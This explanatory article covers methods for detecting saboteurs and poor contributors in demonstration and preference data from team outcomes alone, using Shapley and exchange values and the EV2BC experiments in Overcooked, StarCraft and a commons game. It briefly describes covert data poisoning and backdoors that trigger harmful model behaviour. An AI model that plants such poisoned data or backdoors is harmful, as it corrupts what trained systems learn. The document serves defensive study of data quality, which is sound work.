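# Detecting saboteurs and poor contributors in demonstration and preference data from outcomes

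## What does it mean to find a saboteur from outcomes alone?

AI systems learn much of what they do from records of how people and other agents behave, and some of those records are bad. A contributor is anyone whose data enters the training set, and a saboteur is a contributor who supplies harmful data on purpose. Detecting poor contributors from outcomes means working out whose records make the data worse when nobody has graded the individual actions and the only sign of quality is a result, such as a team's final score.

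A cooking game provides a small, complete example. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, reduced the video game Overcooked to a kitchen with two cooks. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024), in *Select to Perfect*, filled this kitchen with 100 simulated cooks. Seventy-five of them played close to optimally. For the other 25, the researchers reversed the penalties in the planning program that steers a good cook. The program then favored standing in the square beside the counter, which a good cook leaves free because standing there blocks the partner.

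Suppose an analyst receives only a table with three columns: first cook, second cook, and soups served. Outcome-only detection means trying to find the 25 obstructive cooks from that table, without seeing any moves.

### The data and what models do with it

The table is offline data, meaning that collection ended before the analysis began. For human judgements, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes the offline setting, where only a dataset collected beforehand is available, from the online setting, where developers can gather more data as they go. An analyst with online access could pair a suspect with a reliable partner and observe the results, but here the analyst has only the pairings that happened to occur.

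Watching every demonstration is rarely possible either. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical tasks. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours of video in one month, which would take one person about 114 years to watch nonstop.

A demonstration is a record of someone performing a task: the situations they met and the actions they took. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to reproduce the recorded actions. If $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, training minimises

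$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

over all recorded pairs of situation and action. The sum contains no term for whether an action was any good, so a cook who plants himself in front of the counter counts for exactly as much as one who serves soup. As *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) points out about the large robot datasets now in use, the whole approach assumes that the demonstrations are worth imitating.

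In preference data, by contrast, an annotator (the person or system doing the labelling) sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

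Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ on question $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

If the gap is zero, each answer is equally likely to be chosen, and if it is 2, the higher-scoring answer is chosen about 88 per cent of the time. Training fits the scores $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The standard formula does not include the annotator's identity, so someone who deliberately picks the worse answer shifts the scores as much as an honest annotator would, but in the wrong direction.

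### Five contributors with the same low score

In a game from the table where the pair served nothing, one of the cooks may have been careless, able to play but looking at something else. Or the cook may have been unskilled and kept walking into walls.

A third possibility, which is easier to overlook, is that the cook had a sensible plan that the partner did not share. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen in which one player is close to the dishes and the other is better placed to deliver. If both go for a dish, they duplicate the work and leave the onions untouched, though neither is playing badly. The equivalent among annotators is the honest dissenter, who reads both answers carefully and holds a minority view about which is better.

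The remaining two kinds are saboteurs. The first is openly destructive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) rejected training against adversarial partners in this same game because, in many kitchens, such a partner could block the delivery point and prevent any reward. The second is covertly hostile, doing useful work most of the time and causing damage only where it is hard to notice. An extreme form is the backdoor, harmful behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present.

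Why the outcome cannot sort these people out becomes clear in a model of crowd workers by Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*. They give each worker a skill level $d$ and, separately, an intention, honest or adversarial. A task has difficulty $\delta$ and $K$ possible answers, one of them right. The worker can solve the task with probability

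$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(d - \delta)}}$$

where $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between skill and difficulty. A worker who cannot solve the task guesses. An honest worker who can solve it gives the right answer, and a simple adversary who can solve it picks one of the wrong ones. The chance of a correct answer is therefore $p + (1-p)/K$ for the honest worker and $(1-p)/K$ for the adversary.

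With four options and an easy task ($p = 0.9$), an honest worker is right 92.5 per cent of the time and a saboteur 2.5 per cent, so the two are easy to tell apart. On a task far beyond both of them, $p$ is close to zero and each is right 25 per cent of the time. Sabotage takes skill, so an unskilled saboteur produces the same answers as an unskilled honest worker. The model also doesn't separate laziness from lack of skill, since it represents a spammer who clicks at random as a worker with extremely low skill. Kurve and colleagues also define a "crafty" adversary, who answers easy tasks correctly and goes wrong only on harder ones, but their experiments cover only the simple kind.

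Real workers are just as hard to classify. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) gave 1,000 crowd workers a survey containing two simple attention checks. At least one check was failed by 432 workers, and of the 568 who passed both, only 335 answered everything properly. Five experts then read the other 665 workers' answers and sorted the workers by behaviour. More than a fifth of those who had passed the checks but answered badly were "smart deceivers", who followed the format but wrote nonsense, such as "one, two, three" where the survey asked for keywords. About 6 per cent had given valid answers but failed a check. The experts could read every written response, which is far more information than a score, yet the researchers still warn that responses alone cannot reveal what a worker intended.

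Outcomes measure the effect of a contributor's data, but showing that the contributor acted maliciously requires a different kind of evidence. For many purposes the distinction does not matter, since a developer who wants a better model may be glad to drop data from both saboteurs and incompetent contributors. It matters when the developer plans to ban or accuse someone, or when a saboteur can adapt to the filter in ways an incompetent contributor will not.

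### Three things that "outcome" can mean

So far, "outcome" has meant the score of a recorded episode, that is, the soups a pair served in that episode. Two other quantities are often called outcomes as well.

One is the performance of the model that developers train on the data. It can differ from the episode score even when each demonstration was given by one person working alone. *CUPID* (2025), a method for choosing robot training data, starts from the observation that a dataset may contain behaviour that harms the trained model even if every demonstration in it succeeded. For instance, if an operator fumbles three times before getting the cup under the tap, the demonstration still counts as a success, but the model learns to fumble too.

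A recording's episode score and its worth as training material tend to rise together. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared recordings of simulated warehouse robots from early in their training, when they performed poorly, with recordings from the final third. All three learning methods did worst when trained on the early recordings. But the better recordings improved performance mainly on tasks the models had trained on, with only marginal gains on new ones. An episode score is thus decent but inconclusive evidence of a recording's worth as training material.

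According to *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), researchers usually test a quality metric by how accurately it identifies demonstrations already labelled as defective, and seldom by how well a model performs when trained on the filtered data. A metric can score well on the first test by flagging recordings that look odd but don't harm the model's performance.

The other quantity is agreement with fellow annotators, which is an outcome only in a loose sense. Preference data has no task result to measure, so people commonly check whether an annotator's choices match everyone else's, which measures conformity. When opinion is divided, an annotator who always clicks the most popular answer without reading can agree with the others more often than a careful annotator with an unusual view. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025)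 tested common filters on two datasets that still included known spammers. The filters often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in place, and most of the spammers gave answers whose overall pattern looked like anyone else's.

### Why discarding the bad games is not enough

The obvious remedy for the cooking log is to delete the low-scoring games and train on the rest, as Carroll and colleagues did. They collected games between human players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and discarded those that scored below roughly what one person could have managed alone. In their smallest kitchen, the cutoff was 220 points, or eleven soups. They then split each remaining game into two single-player records and used both for behaviour cloning.

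The cutoff is a reasonable way to remove abandoned games, but it wasn't designed to stop sabotage. One able cook with an idle partner scores about as much as one able cook alone, which is right at the cutoff. If that game is kept, the idle partner's record goes into the training set and is treated the same as the able cook's.

In the simulated kitchen, 100 cooks play 4,950 games if each plays once with every other. Both cooks are honest in 2,775 of these games, both are saboteurs in 300, and an honest cook is paired with a saboteur in 1,875. A filter strict enough to remove every mixed game also removes 1,875 records of honest play, a quarter of the honest play in the log, while one lenient enough to keep those games lets in 1,875 records of obstruction. A cutoff in between makes both mistakes, keeping saboteurs whose partners were strong enough to make up for them and removing honest cooks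 who were unlucky in their partners.

Honest pairs can fail too. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' data, scores in the smaller kitchen ranged from 0 to 160 and averaged about 17. If all pairs count equally in that average, the pairs without a saboteur averaged at most about 30. A strict cutoff would therefore discard many games in which nobody did anything wrong.

When teams are larger, even fewer of them are free of saboteurs. If a quarter of a big pool are saboteurs and teams of ten form at random, only about 6 per cent of teams have none.

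No cutoff fixes this, because teammates share one score and any rule based on a single game must treat them alike. Telling them apart requires seeing how scores change across games when the same person plays with different teammates.

### The Shapley value

Economists usually make that comparison with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. When members join a group one at a time, each member's marginal contribution is the change in the group's value when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of their marginal contributions over every order in which the group could form.

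In symbols, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ members and let $v(C)$ be the value of a group $C$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The Shapley value of member $i$ is

$$SV_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - 1 - |C|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change that $i$ makes by joining $C$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$. A member who makes most groups worse gets a negative value.

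The definition does not specify what $v$ measures. It could be the points a team earns or the test performance of a model trained on data from the people in $C$, and the same contributor may score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula to satisfy four conditions:

- A member who never changes any group's value gets zero.
- The values of all members add up to $v(N)$, the value of the whole group.
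- If a score is the sum of two other scores, each member's value is the sum of their values under those two.
- Two members who would add the same amount to every group get the same value.

The last condition, symmetry, requires the formula to give a clumsy cook and a malicious one the same number if both lower every group's score by the same amount, so that number can't show which cook is the saboteur.

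The sum is also impractical because it runs over groups of every size, from a single member up to all but one. With 100 cooks, that means more than $10^{29}$ groups. A log of two-player games contains no score for one cook alone or for three together, so most of the terms have no data. Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed the exchange value for this situation. It swaps one member for another and compares only groups of the same size, so it doesn't need the missing scores.

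## How can a group's score be turned into a score for each member?

Football has the same problem as the two-cook kitchen. A side fields eleven players, so no match shows what a striker would achieve alone or with only four teammates. Cefis, Metulini and Carpita (2026), in *A Model-Based Restricted Shapley Value to Measure the Players' Contribution*, note that groups of any size other than eleven therefore count as worth zero, and that some possible groups of eleven never play together.

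With a simulator, an analyst can produce the missing scores. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) estimated Shapley values for software agents by replaying a game with and without each agent. The game still required an action from the absent agent, so they tried three stand-ins: another agent's actions, random actions, and doing nothing. The choice of stand-in affects the result, since a cook who does nothing may still block the counter. An analyst who has only a finished log of human games can't replay them in this way.

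### Swapping one member for another

The exchange value first appeared in 2023 in a workshop paper, *Who to imitate*, and Franzmeyer and colleagues set it out in full the following year. Take a group $C$ that does not include member $i$, pick someone $j$ who is in it, and put $i$ in $j$'s place. The resulting change in score is the exchange contribution:

$$v\bigl((C \setminus \{j\}) \cup \{i\}\bigr) - v(C)$$

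When every group has $m$ members drawn from a pool of $n$, the exchange value of $i$ is the average of this change over all groups without $i$ and all the people $i$ could replace:

$$EV_i = \frac{1}{m\binom{n-1}{m}} \sum_{\substack{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \\ |C| = m}} \; \sum_{j \in C} \Bigl[v\bigl((C \setminus \{j\}) \cup \{i\}\bigr) - v(C)\Bigr]$$

In the double sum, all the groups containing $i$ appear equally often as the result of a swap, and all the groups without $i$ appear equally often as the starting point. The exchange value is therefore the average score of the groups with $i$ minus the average score of the groups without $i$.

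Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each add 5 points to any pair they join, while Sam, a saboteur, subtracts 5. Each of the three honest pairs scores 10, and each of the three pairs with Sam scores 0.

| Member | Scores with the member | Average | Scores without the member | Average | Exchange value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 10, 0 | 6.67 | 10, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Ben | 10, 10, 0 | 6.67 | 10, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
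| Cleo | 10, 10, 0 | 6.67 | 10, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Sam | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | −10 |

Counting the swaps gives the same numbers. Whenever Sam replaces someone in an honest pair, the score drops from 10 to 0. Ann can make six swaps. In four of them she replaces another honest player, and the score stays the same. In the other two she replaces Sam, and the score rises by 10, so her average change is 20/6, or 3.33.

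Ann and Sam share a score of 0 in the game they played together, so only their games with Ben and Cleo distinguish them.

### How it relates to the Shapley value

In games that allow groups of every size, both measures exist and a simple formula connects them. The exchange value of $i$ is $\bar v_m^{+i} - \bar v_m^{-i}$ averaged over all sizes $m$ from 1 to $n-1$, where $\bar v_m^{+i}$ is the average score of groups of size $m$ that include $i$ and $\bar v_m^{-i}$ is the average score of those that don't. Size $n$ is excluded because it leaves nobody outside the group to swap in.

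The Shapley value gives each size of group the same total weight, $1/n$, and treats all groups of one size equally. So it can be written as

$$SV_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \bigl(\bar v_{k+1}^{+i} - \bar v_k^{-i}\bigr)$$

Each bracket compares a group of $k+1$ with a group of $k$. Now collect the terms by size. The largest group with $i$ is the whole pool, worth $v(N)$, and the smallest group without $i$ is empty, worth 0. Everything else pairs up:

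$$SV_i = \frac{v(N)}{n} + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n-1} \bigl(\bar v_m^{+i} - \bar v_m^{-i}\bigr) = \frac{v(N)}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,EV_i$$

Rearranging gives the formula that Franzmeyer and colleagues prove:

$$EV_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(SV_i - \frac{v(N)}{n}\right)$$

A member's exchange value is their Shapley value minus an equal share of the whole group's score. The difference is then scaled up slightly, by about 1 per cent for 100 cooks. The exchange value and the Shapley value always rank members in the same order.

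Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with two players who score 2 and 4 alone and 10 together. The first player adds 2 when arriving first and 6 when arriving second, which averages to a Shapley value of 4. The second player adds 4 or 8, for a Shapley value of 6. An equal share of 10 is 5, and $n/(n-1)$ is 2, so the exchange values are $2(4-5) = -2$ and $2(6-5) = 2$. Direct calculation gives the same result, since replacing the second player with the first lowers the score from 4 to 2.

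The joint score of 10 has no effect on the exchange values. If the pair scored 100, both Shapley values would rise by 45 and the exchange values would stay at −2 and 2. The first player's exchange value is negative even though it improves every group it joins, because the other player improves the groups it joins by more.

If an analyst sets the scores for the missing team sizes to zero, every term in the derivation vanishes except the one for the size that teams really have, and the Shapley value becomes the exchange value divided by $n$. Sam's would be −2.5. The ranking stays the same, but the values no longer measure how many points a swap is worth.

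### A score relative to the pool

Shapley values add up to the score of the whole group. Subtracting an equal share of that score from each value leaves remainders that add up to zero, so exchange values always sum to zero. At least one member's exchange value must therefore be negative, unless all of them are zero. For example, Ann, Ben and Cleo have exchange values of 3.33 each, and Sam has −10.

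This is easiest to see when scores are additive, meaning that each member $i$ brings a fixed amount $a_i$ to any group and the group's score is the sum of these amounts. Replacing $j$ with $i$ then changes the score by $a_i - a_j$, whoever else is present. Averaged over everyone $i$ might replace, this gives

$$EV_i = a_i - \text{(average of } a_j \text{ over the other members)}$$

Sam's value is $-5 - 5 = -10$, and Ann's is $5 - (5 + 5 - 5)/3 = 3.33$. The formula does not include group size, so values measured in pairs would also hold for teams of three.

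In another pool, three members add 15 each and a fourth adds 5. The pairs score 30 or 20, and the exchange values are again 3.33 for each of the first three members and −10 for the fourth. But this time the fourth member helps every team. An analyst who looked only at the exchange values could not tell the two pools apart. The average score would help if the analyst also knew what a team would score with no contribution from anyone, but this is rarely recorded.

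The same problem arises for an idle member, who never changes any group's score. In the formula above, that member's Shapley value of zero becomes an exchange value of $-v(N)/(n-1)$, which is negative whenever the whole group scores above zero. For example, someone who adds nothing to a pool with three other members who each add 5 gets −5. A member with a negative exchange value is therefore worse than the typical replacement, but not necessarily harmful.

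Percentile cut-offs have the same problem. Suppose a developer discards the bottom quarter of contributors from a pool of four honest cooks, three of whom add 5 points each while the fourth adds 4. The exchange values are 0.33 for each of the three and −1 for the fourth, so the developer discards the fourth. In a pool of equally destructive saboteurs, every exchange value would be zero, and the same rule would provide no basis for choosing among them. A fixed cut-off at, say, −8 points would keep the fourth cook, but the developer would have to justify that choice of value.

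In real teams, members' contributions seldom simply add up. Suppose an honest player, Dan, has replaced Sam. Ann and Ben both always go for the dish, so they score nothing together, while every other pair scores 10. Ann's pairs average 6.67 and the pairs without her average 10, so her exchange value is −3.33, and so is Ben's. Cleo and Dan get 3.33. These values are correct in that a random pair does worse on average with Ann in it, but the fault lies in one combination of players. An exchange value cannot show this because it averages over teammates, but the scores of individual pairs can if the log contains enough of them.

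### Estimating it from an incomplete log

The worked examples used every possible pair. A real log usually covers only some of them, and the natural estimate takes the two averages over whatever games exist. Franzmeyer and colleagues state that the recorded groups must be a uniform random sample of the possible ones for this estimate to be unbiased, meaning right on average. The games with Ann are then a random sample of all the games she could have played, and the same holds for the games without her.

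When groups are not sampled at random, the averages also depend on whom each person plays with. Suppose Ann plays three games with Sam and one with Ben, while Ben and Cleo play four games together. Ann's games average 2.5 points and the other games average 10, so her estimated exchange value is −7.5, although the true value is 3.33. Recording ten times as many games in the same proportions would give the same estimate.

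Someone usually chooses a team's line-up, rather than forming it at random. Cefis and colleagues counted the groups of AC Milan players who took part in attacks ending in a shot during the 2022/23 season. The 18 players they considered could form 199,139 groups of up to ten, but only 431 of those appeared in the data, and most were small. An experimenter can avoid this selection by assigning teams at random. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, randomly assigned each person to several teams and predicted every team's performance from its members' previously measured skills. Some people consistently caused their teams to beat the prediction. This method compares a person with what someone of their skill should achieve, whereas an exchange value compares them with the others in the pool.

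Even with random groups, chance affects a member's average score. If the scores of a member's games have a standard deviation of 20 points (one soup), the average over 16 games has a standard error of 5. Sam's −10 would be suggestive, but the slightly weaker cook's −1 would be too small to distinguish from chance. A percentile cut-off would still flag that cook.

### Choosing whom to imitate

Franzmeyer and colleagues use exchange values to decide whose records a model should learn from. Their rule, EV2BC (short for exchange value to behaviour cloning), keeps the behaviour-cloning loss and adds a switch for each contributor. If $D_i$ is the set of situations and actions recorded from member $i$, training minimises

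$$L_{\text{EV2BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in N} \mathbf{1}[EV_i > c] \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The switch $\mathbf{1}[EV_i > c]$ equals 1 if member $i$'s exchange value is above a threshold $c$ and 0 otherwise. Training therefore uses the data from members above the threshold at full weight and leaves out everyone else's.

Because the rule selects people, it can keep a good player's records from bad games. With $c = 0$, the example with Sam keeps all three records from each of Ann, Ben and Cleo, nine in total. Deleting the games that scored 0 would leave only six. In the simulated kitchen with 100 cooks, a strict filter on games discards a quarter of the honest play, which a perfect ranking of the cooks would keep. Some of the recovered records show an honest cook trying to work around a partner who is in the way. Whether those records help a model depends on the partners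 it will later be paired with.

How many contributors are kept then depends on the threshold $c$, which Franzmeyer and colleagues set at the 90th, 67th or 50th percentile of exchange values in their experiments. These are demanding choices. A threshold at the 67th percentile, applied to the 100 cooks, keeps 33 and drops 67. Since only 25 are saboteurs, at least 42 of the dropped cooks are honest. That may be acceptable to a developer who has plenty of data and wants a model that plays well, but the 67 would be useless as a list of suspects.

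The method also assumes that a member behaves the same way in every episode. Suppose a saboteur adds 5 points in nine games out of ten and takes away 5 in the tenth, for an average contribution of 4. Among three other cooks who each add 5, the saboteur's exchange value is −1, the same as that of an honest cook who always adds 4. EV2BC would keep or drop all of the saboteur's records together, including those from the harmful games.

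### Later methods

Since 2024, researchers have worked on different parts of the problem. Cefis and colleagues address the missing groups and the noise. They treat the players who passed the ball in an attack as a group, so the data include groups of many sizes. A statistical model estimates each group's chance of scoring from features such as the number of passes. They then average each player's marginal contribution over the groups compatible with the observed attacks, rescaling the Shapley weights to sum to one. The players' values no longer add up to the team's total.

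Last, they divide each value by its standard error, which they estimate by resampling the data many times and repeating the calculation. A player with few recorded attacks then needs a larger effect to stand out. The full method requires a record of passes, but an analyst with only a table of scores could still divide exchange values by their standard errors, which would make the threshold $c$ easier to defend.

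*Consistencies in Social Ranking* (Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti, 2026) describes several rules that rank individuals from a ranking of groups, which suit logs that record which team did better but not by how much. The rule nearest to the exchange value is ceteris paribus majority, which Haret and colleagues proposed in 2019. It compares two people by swapping one for the other while keeping the teammates the same, and ranks higher the person whose team does better more often. Ann beats Sam in both comparisons, one with Ben as the partner and one with Cleo, while Ann and Ben tie.

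Counting wins keeps a single outlier score from distorting the ranking, but it ignores the size of each difference. Someone who lowers the team's score by one point in most comparisons therefore ranks below someone who ruins a few games completely. With enough teammates, the comparisons can also fail to produce a ranking, because one person can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first. Exchange values avoid such cycles because they give each person a single number.

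Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, measured the importance of agents in teams of language models both by removing them and by replacing the model behind them with a different one. In teams led by a coordinating agent on PlanCraft, a planning task set in a Minecraft-like world, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even credit, removal scored 0.58 and replacement scored 0.93. Removing the coordinator can stop the whole team from working, whereas a substitute keeps the role filled. The replacement results depended on which substitute the researchers chose. An exchange value is also a replacement measure, with the substitute drawn from the pool, so its meaning changes when the pool does.

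Lu and colleagues also found that the ranking of members depends on which score is used. In a simulated medical team, replacing the model behind the "specialist" agent slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but gave the largest improvement in ethical reasoning. An analyst who filtered that team on accuracy alone would favor the original specialist, even though it harmed the team's ethical reasoning.

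Rerunning the team without each member is expensive, so some systems have a language model estimate each member's contribution instead. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, do this for teams whose members talk to each other, and use Shapley values for simpler teams. Their system updates each agent's credibility after every question, so a member who turns hostile halfway through can lose credibility faster than under a single average over the whole log. The language model's estimates may be weak, however. When Lu and colleagues had a model predict how a PlanCraft team would do without certain agents, its predictions disagreed with actual runs in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed.

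The methods that differ most from EV2BC score individual records or actions instead of whole contributors. *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the team's reward among its members to find good individual records in mixed data, then samples those records more often. Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, score single actions. They train a program to predict a robot team's final result from the current situation, then reveal the robots' actions to it one robot at a time. The advantage of robot $i$'s action is the change in the prediction when that action is revealed, and training keeps only actions with a positive advantage.

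This resembles the Shapley value's marginal contributions, except that Xu and colleagues use one fixed order of robots, while Shapley averages over all orders. Such a filter could in principle keep the nine good games of the saboteur who plays well in nine out of ten, and drop the harmful parts of the tenth. It needs the recorded situations and actions, and it is only as good as the learned predictions. The filter is one of three stages in Xu and colleagues' training procedure, along with new data collection and further practice. Together, the three stages raised average success by 44 percentage points on tasks with two real robot arms.

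## How well has this worked on data that contains saboteurs?

In 2024, Franzmeyer and colleagues published what is still the fullest test of exchange values on data with known saboteurs. They ran it in two Overcooked kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, according to Carroll and colleagues, the cooks have to travel between opposite corners of a loop, and they keep bumping into each other if they circle in different directions.

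### The cooking experiments

In each kitchen, 100 simulated cooks, 25 of them saboteurs, played games of 400 time steps. The researchers estimated every cook's exchange value and applied EV2BC, the rule that clones only contributors above a threshold. They set the threshold at the median, so the model learned from 50 cooks. The trained model then controlled both cooks in a new game, and its score was the points the pair earned.

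The researchers compared EV2BC with three other methods. Plain behaviour cloning copied all 100 cooks. A group filter copied every cook who took part in a game that scored above the median. The third method was offline reinforcement learning, which estimates from a fixed log which actions lead to higher rewards. For this, the researchers used the OMAR algorithm and gave it the game's score as a single reward at the last step.

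They also built a second dataset in which the cooks ranged from fully obstructive to close to optimal, depending on a setting in the planning program that was drawn at random for each cook. The table gives average points and standard deviations over five runs.

| Kitchen and data | Plain cloning | Group filter | Offline RL | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, 25% saboteurs | 40.8 ± 12.7 | 64.8 ± 7.6 | 25.6 ± 8.9 | 104.2 ± 10.3 |
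| Coordination Ring, 25% saboteurs | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 14.6 ± 2.5 | 9.5 ± 3.5 | 12.4 ± 2.7 |
| Cramped Room, varied cooks | 10.8 ± 2.1 | 54.2 ± 5.5 | 6.4 ± 3.2 | 91.6 ± 12.1 |
| Coordination Ring, varied cooks | 15.4 ± 4.5 | 24.0 ± 4.7 | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 30.2 ± 6.9 |

In Cramped Room, EV2BC scores 104.2 points, or about five soups a game, compared with two for plain cloning and three for the group filter. Its lead over the group filter is about seven times the standard error of the difference, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain it.

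The group filter did worse because scores don't cleanly separate games played by honest pairs from those played by mixed pairs, whereas exchange values average each cook's results over many partners. With a clean separation, the filter could in principle have done as well, since more than half of the possible pairings contain two honest cooks.

In Coordination Ring, with a quarter of the cooks hostile, the group filter scored highest, by 2.2 points, but that lead is only 1.4 standard errors. All four methods scored within about a quarter of a soup of one another, and none produced a competent cook.

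The likely reason is the data. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that games in this set averaged only 3 points, which is about one soup every seven games. Even if pairs of honest cooks earned every point, and all pairs count equally, those pairs would average little more than 5 points. The honest cooks' exchange values would then exceed the saboteurs' by about 4 points on average, compared with as much as 23 in Cramped Room. A gap of 4 points may still be enough to rank cooks who each play hundreds of games, but picking out the honest cooks does little good if they hardly ever serve soup. A model cloned from human players scored about 105 in the same kitchen, so the kitchen itself isn't the obstacle.

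In the Cramped Room dataset, honest pairs averaged at most about 30 points, yet the model that copied the better half of the cooks scored 104. This is surprising because, as Carroll and colleagues remark, imitation typically cannot exceed the demonstrator's performance. Perhaps two copies of one model get in each other's way less than two separate planners do. The "close to optimal" cooks were not playing well together, and some of EV2BC's gain may come from something other than removing saboteurs. A model cloned from only the 75 honest cooks would have helped settle this, but it was not among the four methods compared.

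Offline reinforcement learning performed poorly. It scored about 12 points on the human data too, where plain cloning reached 153 in Cramped Room. A single reward after 400 steps gives such an algorithm very little to learn from, whether or not the data contains saboteurs.

### Human players, StarCraft and a shared resource

The other experiments involved no known saboteurs. They show whether exchange values help with contributors of uneven quality. In the table below, the cooking scores are points, the StarCraft scores are the game's own rewards, and the last six rows give quantities of a resource.

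| Data | Plain cloning | Group filter | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cooks, Cramped Room | 153.3 ± 11.5 | 163.3 ± 6.1 | 170.9 ± 6.8 |
| Human cooks, Coordination Ring | 104.9 ± 12.4 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 114.9 ± 5.1 |
| StarCraft, five units against five | 12.1 ± 1.8 | 15.4 ± 2.4 | 17.4 ± 1.6 |
| StarCraft, three against five | 13.1 ± 2.0 | 16.6 ± 1.9 | 20.3 ± 2.4 |
| StarCraft, six against eight | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 9.1 ± 0.9 | 10.0 ± 0.9 |
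| 12 consumers, resource left at the end | 2,694 ± 139 | 5,324 ± 211 | 10,577 ± 307 |
| 12 consumers, total consumed | 50.6 | 100.0 ± 20.1 | 342.8 ± 49.4 |
| 12 consumers, least anyone consumed | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 4.6 ± 1.0 | 44.2 ± 6.4 |
| 120 consumers, resource left at the end | 2,029 ± 61 | 3,401 ± 101 | 8,123 ± 601 |
| 120 consumers, total consumed | 38.9 ± 10.4 | 77.1 ± 14.1 | 270.0 ± 50.0 |
| 120 consumers, least anyone consumed | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 3.5 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 7.1 |

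Carroll and colleagues collected the human games, gathering only about 16 per kitchen, and had already discarded the worst. EV2BC's gains on these games are modest. Its leads over plain cloning in Cramped Room and over the group filter in Coordination Ring are about three standard errors or more, but its other two leads are under two standard errors.

These results also relied on players' recorded actions, not outcomes alone. Each human player's identifier appeared in only one game, so the scores alone gave both partners the same credit. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore grouped players with similar recorded actions and estimated one exchange value for each group.

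The StarCraft agents control units that must fight together while each sees only part of the battlefield. The researchers created 200 agents by saving copies of programs at different stages of training, so the bad ones were undertrained rather than trained to lose. The log covered 100 of roughly a billion possible teams. With five-unit teams, each agent appeared about two or three times, too few for a reliable average, so the researchers again used recorded behaviour to group similar agents. They had also filtered the data by team score beforehand. EV2BC clearly beat plain cloning in all three battles, but its lead over the group filter exceeded two standard errors only in the three-against-five battle.

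EV2BC's largest relative gains came from Tragedy of the Commons, a game in which several consumers draw on a resource that they can exhaust. One pool had 12 consumers playing in threes and another had 120 playing in tens, all following fixed rules. On every measure, EV2BC scored between two and ten times as much as the group filter, which keeps or drops whole teams. But the design favors EV2BC. The researchers imitated only consumers above the 90th percentile, which means one or two in the pool of 12, so any team of three that the group filter keeps includes someone below the cutoff. The group filter doesn't have this problem in a cooking game with mostly honest cooks.

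### Policy scores and detection rates

These numbers all measure how well a trained model performs, not the share of saboteurs that EV2BC caught or the share of honest contributors it wrongly excluded. The median threshold excluded at least 25 of the 75 honest cooks. The researchers set the percentiles based on how much data they had, not on how many contributors they believed to be bad. With 60 saboteurs in the pool, the same median threshold would have let in at least ten of them.

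The share of saboteurs caught is harder to bound. Dropping half the cooks at random would leave saboteurs as about a quarter of the rest, and the model would presumably play about as well as with plain cloning. The rise from 40.8 to 104.2 points is therefore good indirect evidence that most saboteurs ended up in the lower half. It doesn't show whether EV2BC excluded 20 of them or all 25, since a model may still play well with a few saboteurs among its 50 cooks. Franzmeyer and colleagues also report that exchange values correlated strongly with the setting that made a cook helpful or obstructive. But they calculated this with every possible pairing in the data, and a correlation doesn't give the error rate at a particular cutoff. They warn that exchange values can be misused in systems that judge individuals.

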